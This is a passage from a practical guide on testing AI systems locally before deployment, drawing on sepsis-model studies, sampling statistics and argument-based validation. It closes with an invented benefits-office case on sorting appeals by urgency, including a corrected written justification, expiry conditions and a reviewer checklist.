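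The choice of outcome definition can change the result as much as the choice of model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran Epic's revised model silently on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital group and evaluated the same scores for the same patients against three established definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the base rate was 2.9, 2.0 or 1.2 per cent. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, and the share of alerts that were correct ranged from about 6 to 11 per cent.

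Small errors in the reference matter most when the condition is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applications are ineligible and the system flags exactly those 10. If the reference wrongly labels 2 per cent of the eligible applications as ineligible, it adds about 20 false cases to the 10 real ones. The system then appears to catch only a third of ineligible applications, although it made no mistakes. Before concluding that the system is at fault, the manager should have someone re-examine the files on which the system and the reference disagree.

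### Checking groups separately

A cutoff can perform acceptably on average and still suit hardly anyone. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, the single cutoff of 25 worked very differently for young and old patients.

| Age | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% |

About a third of the older patients without sepsis triggered an alert, while nearly two-thirds of the youngest patients with sepsis did not. Only 54 patients in the youngest group had sepsis, and 19 of them triggered an alert, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from about 24 to 49 per cent.

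The same researchers found similar performance across racial groups, and Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those linked to the base rate. But TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports that Epic's separate model for children detected 36 per cent of sepsis cases overall and only 22 per cent among Black children in eight New York emergency departments. A reassuring result for a group at one hospital therefore doesn't justify skipping the check at another.

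The groups should also reflect how cases arrive. Dutta and colleagues found that the best-balanced cutoff was 9 for all encounters but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The housing office could compare typed applications with handwritten ones, English with Spanish, and tenants with one employer to those with several. It may be reasonable to set different cutoffs for different kinds of paperwork, but setting them by ethnic group would probably be illegal. If the system does worse for one ethnic group, the office should look for the cause or stop using the system for that decision.

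### How many cases to test

Suppose the office tests n cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, and for reasonably large n it is close to

3 ÷ n

After 100 clean cases, the failure rate could plausibly still be 3 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 1 per cent, the office needs 299 clean cases (the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is less than 0.05), which takes about 50 hours of a caseworker's time.

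If one case fails, the office needs 473 cases to support the same claim, and if two fail it needs 628. It should choose the number of cases in advance. If the manager ran a new batch of 299 cases whenever the previous one contained a failure, a system with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would have a 40 per cent chance of producing a batch with no failures within ten tries.

Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent would get through 299 cases without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. If a single case fails, the office hasn't yet shown that the rate is below 1 per cent, but the failure doesn't prove that the rate is above it.

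These figures depend on the cases being a random sample of those the system will handle. Three hundred applications from a single apartment block, all with the same landlord's form, cover far fewer than 300 different situations.

The relevant sample size for an error rate is the number of cases in which that error could occur. If 30 of 300 applications are ineligible, only those 30 can reveal a miss. A system that catches 24 of them has a measured sensitivity of 80 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from about 63 to 90 per cent. To show that the system misses fewer than 1 in 100 ineligible applications, the office would need to test it on 299 of them without a miss. If 1 per cent of applications are ineligible, the office would have to collect about 30,000 applications to find that many, which is two and a half years' work.

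The office can reach that number sooner by adding old applications that caseworkers correctly refused. It can measure sensitivity and specificity from the enlarged sample, but not the share of flags that are correct, because the sample contains far more ineligible applications than the office normally receives.

### Combining general and local results

The supplier may already have tested the system on benefit forms elsewhere. Suppose it failed 20 of 2,000 general tests (1 per cent) and 4 of 100 local tests (4 per cent). The manager could ignore the general tests, add them to the local ones as if they came from the same office, or include them but give them less weight.

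Statisticians have a standard way to apply the discount, which they call a power prior. They multiply both the general failures and the general tests by a weight, a, between 0 and 1. The calculation also needs a starting assumption about the failure rate. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before the tests, which has the same effect as adding one failure and one success. The estimate is then

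(1 + 4 + 20a) ÷ (2 + 100 + 2,000a)

| Weight of the general tests | Local cases they are worth | Estimated failure rate | Probability that the rate is above 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.9% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 2.3% | 20% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.2% | Almost 0 |

If the office accepts a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, the outcome depends on the weight. A supplier will prefer full weight and a sceptical manager may prefer none, so whoever chooses the weight has to defend it.

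In the second column, a weight of 0.1 means that the supplier's tests count as much as 200 of the office's own cases, twice the number it has collected. That might be fair if the supplier tested on nearly the same forms, scanners and income rules as the office uses. If the supplier's tests were general-knowledge questions, the right weight would be zero, because they measure something else.

Results from other offices are better evidence of how much weight to give the supplier's figure than a judgment of similarity. If the figure had closely predicted the failure rate in ten similar offices, the manager could justify giving it a high weight. If the rates in those offices had ranged from 1 to 6 per cent, a low weight would be safer. The sepsis results would support giving only a low weight to another hospital's figures.

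The manager should set the weight given to the supplier's results before looking at the local ones, then check whether the two conflict. If the supplier's 1 per cent failure rate also held in the county, the chance of four or more failures in 100 cases would be about 2 per cent. That is a reason to lower the weight, or to find out what was different about the four files that failed. Raising the weight because the local results were disappointing would defeat the purpose of testing locally.

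It also helps to calculate the weight at which the decision changes. The estimate falls below 3 per cent once the weight exceeds about 0.05, at which point the 2,000 general tests count as roughly 97 local cases. The dispute is then about whether those tests should count as much as the office's own 100 cases. If nobody can settle that, testing another 200 local cases would probably be more useful than further argument.

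The weight is partly a guess, but so are the alternatives, since ignoring the general tests sets it at 0 and pooling everything sets it at 1. The weight can also depend on whether the supplier's results are better or worse than the county's. Failures carry over more reliably than successes, so the manager would have reason to give the supplier's results more weight if they were worse.

### Why the cutoff may have to move

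Even if a system's sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new office, its flags may be correct more or less often there. For example, a system with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity might screen 1,000 applications.

| | Base rate of 10% | Base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible applications | 100 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Eligible applications | 900 | 990 |
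| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are true | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 8 ÷ 107 = 7.5% |

In the first office, almost half of flagged files contain a real problem. In the second, 12 or 13 of every 14 flags are mistaken, so caseworkers may soon stop reading them carefully. A supplier that had worked only with the first office could honestly call the system useful.

The mix of cases at a single site can also change quickly. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

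The right cutoff also depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that an application is ineligible, C1 the cost of a false alarm and C2 the cost of a miss. Acting on the application has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, since the action is a mistake only if the application is eligible. Not acting has an expected cost of p × C2. Acting is cheaper when p is greater than

C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

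The cutoff depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is four times as bad, the cutoff is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. The office still has to judge how bad a wrongful refusal is, but to use the formula it has to make that judgment openly.

The probabilities must also be well calibrated. For example, about 30 per cent of the applications given a 30 per cent probability of being ineligible should be ineligible. Scores often aren't calibrated this way, and Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 from the Epic model did not mean a 60 per cent risk of sepsis. The same caution applies to a language model's output that it is "90 per cent sure".

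A system that is calibrated in one office may also be miscalibrated in another. Suppose its probabilities were accurate in an office where 10 per cent of applications are ineligible, and the county differs only in that 1 per cent are. The odds that any given application is ineligible are then 11 times lower than the system's probabilities imply, so a stated probability of 50 per cent means about 8 per cent. An office that wants to act at a true probability of 10 per cent would have to raise the system's cutoff from 10 to 55 per cent.

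The safest approach is to measure what each score means locally. Suppose the supplier recommends flagging scores of 50 or more, and the housing office runs the system silently on 3,000 applications over three months. Caseworkers check all 600 files that score at least 30 and a random 300 of the other 2,400. The checks take 150 hours.

| Score | Applications | Ineligible | Share ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
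| 80 to 100 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 50 to 79 | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 30 to 49 | 300 | 18 | 6% |
| Under 30 | 2,400 | About 8, from 1 in the sample of 300 | 0.3% |

The decision now depends on what a flag does:

- **Keep the cutoff.** A flag delays payment by a few days, and the office judges a miss four times as bad as a false alarm. It should act above 20 per cent, so the supplier's cutoff of 50 is right.
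- **Move it.** A flag only prompts a caseworker to look at the file, which costs $50, and a miss costs $950. The office should act above 5 per cent and lower the cutoff to 30. It would then catch about 138 of the 146 ineligible applications instead of 120, but its caseworkers would have to open 600 files instead of 300.
- **Reject it.** A flag stops payment automatically, and the office puts the average cost of wrongly doing so at $4,000. It should act only above 81 per cent, and no range of scores comes close.

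The third result is not unusual. Dutta and colleagues found that the share of true alerts never exceeded 50 per cent, even with very high cutoffs, so no cutoff would have made the model suitable for an action that required most alerts to be true. They also used decision curve analysis, which weighs true alerts against false ones under different assumptions about how much each matters, and found that the model was worthwhile only when false alarms did little harm.

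Staff time also limits the choice of cutoff. In the same study, the best-balanced cutoff for emergency admissions would have flagged 36 per cent of those patients. If the county's caseworkers can open only 400 flagged files in three months, they can't keep up with a cutoff of 30, and the office has to hire people or accept more misses.

The estimate for the lowest scores is also uncertain. Finding one ineligible application in a sample of 300 is consistent with as many as 44 among the 2,400. If there were 44, a cutoff of 30 would catch only about 76 per cent of ineligible applications, not 95. And because the office chose the cutoff to suit these files, it will probably perform a little better on them than on the next batch. The manager should check the new cutoff on another month's applications before anyone relies on it.

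### Harms too rare to test

Some errors are too rare to measure this way. To show that the system sends one tenant's refusal to another tenant no more than once in 10,000 applications, the office would need about 30,000 applications without that error. The manager can still learn something by studying more common events that lead up to the harm. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on medical AI, recommends a similar approach for silent trials, which can measure an earlier outcome correlated with the one that matters.

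One way to test a system locally is to create the dangerous situation on purpose. The office could build 100 test files in which two tenants in the same building have the same name. If the system confuses the tenants in five of those files, and records show that 48 of last year's 12,000 applications involved such a pair, the office should expect about two or three confusions a year (5 per cent of 48) before any clerk checks the result. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for documented stress tests with unusual images, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before a system goes live. Such tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

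Near misses can help the office estimate how many errors get through. Suppose clerks stop six wrongly addressed letters in the first 3,000 live applications. The manager then plants 50 wrong letters, and the clerks catch 45, or 90 per cent. The six are probably about 90 per cent of the real errors, so roughly two or three wrong letters a year get through. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. If the clerks catch only 70 per cent of real errors, about ten wrong letters a year get through. The office should record near misses from the first day. A sudden drop in their number may only mean that clerks have stopped looking.

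The office can then release the system in stages, at first to one team, with a clerk approving every letter. The silent trial helps the office decide how large the first stage should be. After 299 clean cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, so a release covering 100 applications might cause up to one serious error on average. That is a reasonable size for the first stage if the office could find and reverse one such error in time. After 3,000 clean cases, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 0.1 per cent, and the next stage could cover 1,000 applications with the same expected number of errors. The manager should decide beforehand which event would stop the release and who has the authority to stop it.

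A staged release is only acceptable when the office can correct the harm. It makes no sense when the risk is that the system helps someone build a biological weapon, because even one failure is unacceptable. An eviction lies in between, because an appeal may succeed but come too late. For eviction decisions, the office could keep the system permanently at the stage where it lists missing documents and a caseworker decides.

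## Writing the justification and stating when it lapses

The people who run a local test learn things their successors won't know, such as which files they left out, why they chose the cutoff and what the supplier told them on the phone. An auditor, judge or new manager may later have to check the decision without their help, so the office has to write out its reasoning, including the steps that seemed too obvious to mention.

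### Arguments that another person can check

Specialists in educational testing have worked on this problem for decades. Michael Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature gave much better guidance on how to collect evidence about a test than on which evidence to collect, so testers were tempted to gather whatever was easiest. He proposed writing an interpretive argument, which lays out every step from a test score to a decision, and a validity argument, which gives the reasons for believing those steps.

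Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right skills reliably, and that the cutoff separates students who have enough skill from those who don't. It also makes assumptions that it may never write down, such as that the remedial course teaches the missing algebra and that students who pass the test would gain little from the course. If the remedial course is useless, the placement system fails even with a perfect test.

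Kane thought that faults in an argument usually come from doubtful assumptions rather than bad logic, and that unstated assumptions cause the most trouble. He advised testers to aim their evidence at the most doubtful steps. In later work that Reynolds quotes, Kane added that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not compensate for weaknesses elsewhere. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies his approach to machine learning by asking evaluators to specify the conditions under which each step from a benchmark score to a conclusion is valid.

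Specialists disagree about what "validity" should cover. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that it now refers to two incompatible concerns, namely what a score means and whether people should use the test for a given purpose. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the definition in the American testing standards, which combines them. An office can avoid the dispute by giving each concern its own paragraph. A reader may accept that a model reads appeals accurately and still oppose using it, perhaps because of the cost.

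Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write a similar document called a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues warn that an organisation may build its system on another company's model, which can change without notice after the safety case is finished. They also say thresholds for compute, capability or safety scores are often incomplete or dependent on context, so anyone who relies on several should explain the choice and what happens when the thresholds conflict.

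Lee and colleagues' main example is a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score suppliers' bids. Bids have no objectively correct score, so they compared the new arrangement with the old one on 200 synthetic bids. Inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0 per cent with two people and 2.8 per cent with one person and the model, and the office had set a tolerance of 5 per cent. The claim was that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one, but these results show only that reviewers disagree about as much as before. Two reviewers can agree because they make the same mistake, and real bids may be messier than synthetic ones.

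Combining both traditions gives a justification with seven parts.

| Part | What the author writes | How someone else can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system version, the task, the cases it covers and a result that could turn out to be false | Ask what evidence would prove it wrong |
| Thresholds | The value, date and source of each threshold cited, and what its makers set it to do | Read the law or the developer's document |
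| Differences | How the conditions of each test differ from those in the office | Compare the test report with the contract |
| Evidence | Each step from the evidence to the claim, and how well the evidence supports it | Look for a missing step |
| Doubts | What nobody has tested, and what the office will do about it | Ask the staff who will use the system |
| Expiry | An end date and the events that reopen the decision earlier | Ask who would notice each event |
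| Responsibility | The person who owns the decision and the person who checked it | Contact them |

For the evidence, Reynolds suggests labelling each step as supported, defeated or unresolved, and illustrates this with a constructed example. A law firm tests a research assistant on two kinds of request and will accept defects in up to 3 per cent of memos after a lawyer's review. For requests about termination clauses, 1 of 200 reviewed memos has a defect. The upper confidence bound is 2.35 per cent, so the claim is supported. When the testers add irrelevant cases to the search results, 2 of 200 have a defect and the upper bound rises to 3.11 per cent, so the claim is unresolved under those conditions. For requests about notice periods, 18 of 200 have a defect, so the claim is defeated.

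The firm can use the assistant for termination clauses without knowing whether the underlying model is good at law in general. The firm can't tell whether the developer's benchmark score predicted the result, because it tested only one system. Reynolds calls this replacement because the local evidence takes the place of the benchmark without confirming it.

### An invented case: sorting appeals by urgency

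The following case and all its figures are invented. The county's benefits office receives 6,000 appeals a year from people whose benefits it has refused or cut. About one in ten is urgent, meaning that the person could lose housing, food, heating or medical treatment within 30 days. Urgent appeals get a hearing within ten days, while the others wait about three months. A clerk now reads each letter and picks out the urgent ones. The office would like a general model to do this, and an official has drafted a justification:

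> We propose to use the model to sort appeals by urgency. Its developer trained it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it is below all of the developer's capability thresholds. It scored 88 per cent on a legal benchmark, above our minimum of 85 per cent. We therefore consider the risk low.

To examine each of the three claims, a reviewer can write down what would have to be true for it to support the conclusion.

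For the compute claim, that sentence is "Models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP rarely overlook an urgent appeal." Nobody has evidence for this, and compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task. The figure does show that the developer won't have to produce a transparency report on this model under New York's Act, so the office may itself have to ask for more of the documentation.

The claim about capability thresholds depends on the premise that a model that gives little help with weapons or cyberattacks can tell which appeals are urgent. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and a placeholder where a developer would define one for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the cyberattack tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would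 take a typical expert eight hours. Whether a model can do that does not show whether it would notice an eviction date in a letter.

If the developer's finding covers the version the office is buying, it gives the office a reason not to assess those catastrophic risks itself. Lee and colleagues describe a type of argument that infers acceptable risk from compliance with a safety framework. This argument works only for the risks the framework addresses, which don't include an urgent appeal being put in the wrong queue.

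The benchmark claim is the most relevant. It depends on the assumption that a model that answers legal questions well will also recognise urgent appeals. This is plausible, since both tasks require careful reading. But urgency often depends on a fact that the writer mentions in passing, such as insulin that runs out on Friday. A model that is good at law might even put people with strong legal cases ahead of people in desperate situations.

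The office also needs to know what the benchmark measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of the ability they tested or no definition, and slightly less than half had no reported evidence or reasoning to show that they measured that ability.

The justification for the 85 per cent minimum also leaves out an assumption, the same one Kane describes for the algebra cutoff. It assumes that models scoring above 85 per cent find enough urgent appeals and that models scoring below it miss too many. The office has never used its own appeals to compare a model that scores 80 with one that scores 90.

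### The missing local evidence

The draft leaves out how many urgent appeals the system would miss and how many ordinary ones it would put in the urgent queue. It also leaves out how many urgent appeals the clerks miss now, so nobody could tell whether the system would be an improvement. It doesn't cover handwritten letters, letters in other languages or the system's effect on the clerks' work.

The office therefore ran the system silently on 1,500 appeals from September to November 2026, while clerks sorted them as usual. Two experienced caseworkers judged the urgency of every appeal without seeing how the system or the clerks had sorted it, and a third settled disagreements. At six minutes per appeal, the two caseworkers needed 300 hours in total. They classed 150 appeals as urgent.

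| Who marks appeals as urgent | Urgent appeals missed, out of 150 | Ordinary appeals in the urgent queue | Total in the urgent queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks alone | 21 | 71 | 200 |
| System alone | 15 | 120 | 255 |
| Clerks or system | 6 | 156 | 300 |

Before the trial, the office had decided to replace the clerks' sorting only if the system clearly missed fewer urgent appeals. A difference of 15 against 21 could easily be chance. The office had also chosen a narrower fallback, in which the system can add appeals to the urgent queue but can't remove any. This won't save the clerks any time, although saving time was one of the office's reasons for wanting the system.

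### The corrected justification in full

> Decision on sorting appeals by urgency, 14 December 2026
>
> 1. Claim. From 4 January 2027, a clerk will sort every appeal as now. The system (model version 3.2 with the supplier's instructions of 28 August 2026) will then read the same letter and may add the appeal to the urgent queue. We expect clerks and the system together to miss fewer than 10 per cent of urgent appeals. Clerks alone missed 14 per cent in our trial.
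>
> 2. Thresholds. The developer reports training compute below 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in New York's definition of a frontier model. It also reports that this version is below its own capability thresholds, which concern catastrophic risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. The model scored 88 per cent on a legal benchmark, which we used only to decide which model to try first. We do not treat any of this as evidence that the model recognises urgent appeals.
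>
> 3. Differences. The benchmark consists of typed legal questions in English. We receive scanned letters, some of them handwritten or in Spanish, from people who may not realise their case is urgent.
>
> 4. Evidence. The trial supports two claims. The first is that the system finds urgent appeals that clerks miss. It found 15 of the 21 they missed, so together they missed 6 of 150, or 4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 8 per cent). The second is that hearing officers can handle the longer urgent queue, which held 300 appeals in three months when they can hear 330. Two questions are unresolved. We do not know whether the results will hold in winter, when we receive more appeals about heating. We also do not know whether clerks will sort as carefully when they know that the system checks the letters after them, because they did not see its results in the trial.
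>
> 5. Doubts. Clerks and the system together missed 4 of the 24 handwritten urgent letters, so a second clerk will read every handwritten letter. Only 11 urgent letters were in Spanish, which is too few to judge. The system adds about 33 appeals a month to the urgent queue, of which about 5 are urgent. We accept the extra hearings because a late hearing can cost someone their home. Clerks will not see the system's result until they have recorded their own.
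>
> 6. Expiry. This decision ends on 30 June 2027. We will reopen it earlier if the supplier changes the model, its instructions or the text-recognition software; if the system gains access to other records; if anyone else starts to use it; if it finds more than 10 urgent appeals in a month that clerks missed; if the urgent queue exceeds 110 appeals in a month; or if someone loses housing or medical treatment while an urgent appeal waits in the ordinary queue. If we cannot settle the matter within five working days, we will switch the system off and clerks will sort alone.
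>
> 7. Responsibility. Rosa Alvarez, appeals manager, owns this decision and can switch the system off. Tom Becker of internal audit, who does not report to her, checked the trial data and this document.

The office's case does not depend on the paragraph on thresholds. It keeps the paragraph because people who have heard about the compute figure or the benchmark score will look for them and may otherwise assume they count in the system's favour.

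Naming an auditor follows the same principle as Measure 8.1 of the EU Code, which separates the people who manage a model's systemic risks from those who oversee the process and those who provide assurance that it works. At larger developers, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. A small office can't fill four roles, but it can usually find one person outside the project to check the document.

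### When the justification lapses

Under Measure 7.2 of the EU Code, a developer explains to the AI Office why it considers its model's systemic risks acceptable, and lists the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.6, the developer updates its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined, for example because one of the listed conditions has come true.

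Besides a change in the model or its use, the European Commission's examples of what can make a justification lapse include serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one, and new developments that weaken the external validity of the developer's tests. Each update, including the six-monthly one for the most capable models, has a version number, a date and an account of what changed and why.

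An office can copy this approach, but it needs its own list of conditions. The developer's justification concerns systemic risk, so it can still hold after the benefits office's justification has failed. Customers also may not know when the developer changes the model. The benefits office has less need for the extra time that the Code allows developers, because its clerks still sort every letter and it can switch the system off the same day.

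| Event | How the office might notice | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model without notice | Run the same 60 old appeals every week and compare the results | Performance on the labelled appeals from the trial |
| The system gains new tools or data | Read the supplier's release notes and compare the system's permissions with the contract | Errors that the new source could introduce, as well as overall performance |
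| New people use the system | Review the list of accounts each month | Whether they have the same task, training and instructions |
| An incident or near miss occurs here or in another office | Record complaints and ask the supplier about other customers | The step that failed, and every claim that depends on it |
| A regulator or developer revises a threshold | Check the source of each threshold cited | Any sentence that relies on the old value, and any new safeguards in the model |
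| The appeals change | Count urgent, handwritten and foreign-language letters each month | Whether the trial still represents them |

If a silent update changed 5 per cent of the system's results, the weekly set of 60 appeals would show at least one change about 95 per cent of the time. The office should first run the set several times on the version it tested, because a language model may classify the same letter differently on different days even without an update.

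Reynolds argues that an update to the system requires redoing only the steps it affects, so the office can reuse its definition of urgency and the labels that caseworkers spent 300 hours producing. Running a new version on the stored appeals might take an afternoon. The office should not share those appeals with the supplier, who could otherwise tune the system to them. If the supplier won't keep a version fixed or explain what it changed, Reynolds would give only a narrower or conditional approval. Reynolds also thinks that frequent changes sometimes make a use impractical.

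If New York lowered its threshold and the model now exceeded it, the official's draft would lose one of its three reasons for calling the risk low. With the corrected version, the office would only have to amend a sentence in the paragraph on thresholds.

A developer's finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold could matter more, because the developer might respond by adding filters that block some of the most urgent appeals, such as those that mention an overdose. The office should treat new filters as a model update.

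The decision also needs an end date, because some changes happen too gradually for anyone to report them. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) notes Kane's point that the uses of a score change as people's needs change. Hearing officers might come to see a place in the urgent queue as a sign that an appeal is strong, although the office tested the system only for urgency. The office would then be using the system's output for a purpose it had never justified, even though nobody had changed the software or the contract.

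### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer without time to repeat a test can still find many faults from the wording. Some of the phrases that signal a fault resemble the sample arguments that Lee and colleagues use to illustrate types of reasoning. In one sample, an updated model is judged safe because people have used earlier versions safely for more than a year and the new version does at least as well on safety benchmarks. Lee and colleagues caution that such reasoning depends on how well the tests represent real conditions, but a writer who copies the sample may leave that caution out.

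| Fault | Wording that betrays it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The writer uses a trigger as a clearance | "Below the threshold, so low-risk" | What happens to someone whose model is above it? |
| The threshold has no stated purpose | "Meets the required threshold" | Who requires it, and for what? |
| A step is missing | "Scored 88 per cent and is therefore suitable" | Which sentence would connect the score to the task? |
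| One label covers two different tasks | "Proven on legal work" | What exactly did the model do in the test? |
| The tested version may not be the one in use | "The developer has assessed the model" | Which version, with which tools and instructions? |
| The writer borrows another system's record | "Other offices have used it safely for a year" | How would those offices have noticed a failure? |
| The writer treats agreement as correctness | "Matches our staff 97 per cent of the time" | How often are the staff right? |
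| An average hides a weak group | "Overall accuracy is high" | What are the results for handwritten letters? |
| Strong evidence covers for weak evidence | "Taken together, the evidence is convincing" | Which step has the least support? |
| Nobody has tested the human check | "A human remains in the loop" | How many errors did reviewers catch in the trial? |
| The writer treats silence as a good result | "We know of no problems" | Who was looking, and how? |
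| The author may have set the limit after seeing the results | "An acceptable number of errors" | What was the limit, and on what date did someone write it down? |
| The justification has no expiry | "We will review the system as appropriate" | On what date, and after which events? |
| Nobody owns the decision | "The project team will monitor performance" | Who can switch the system off? |
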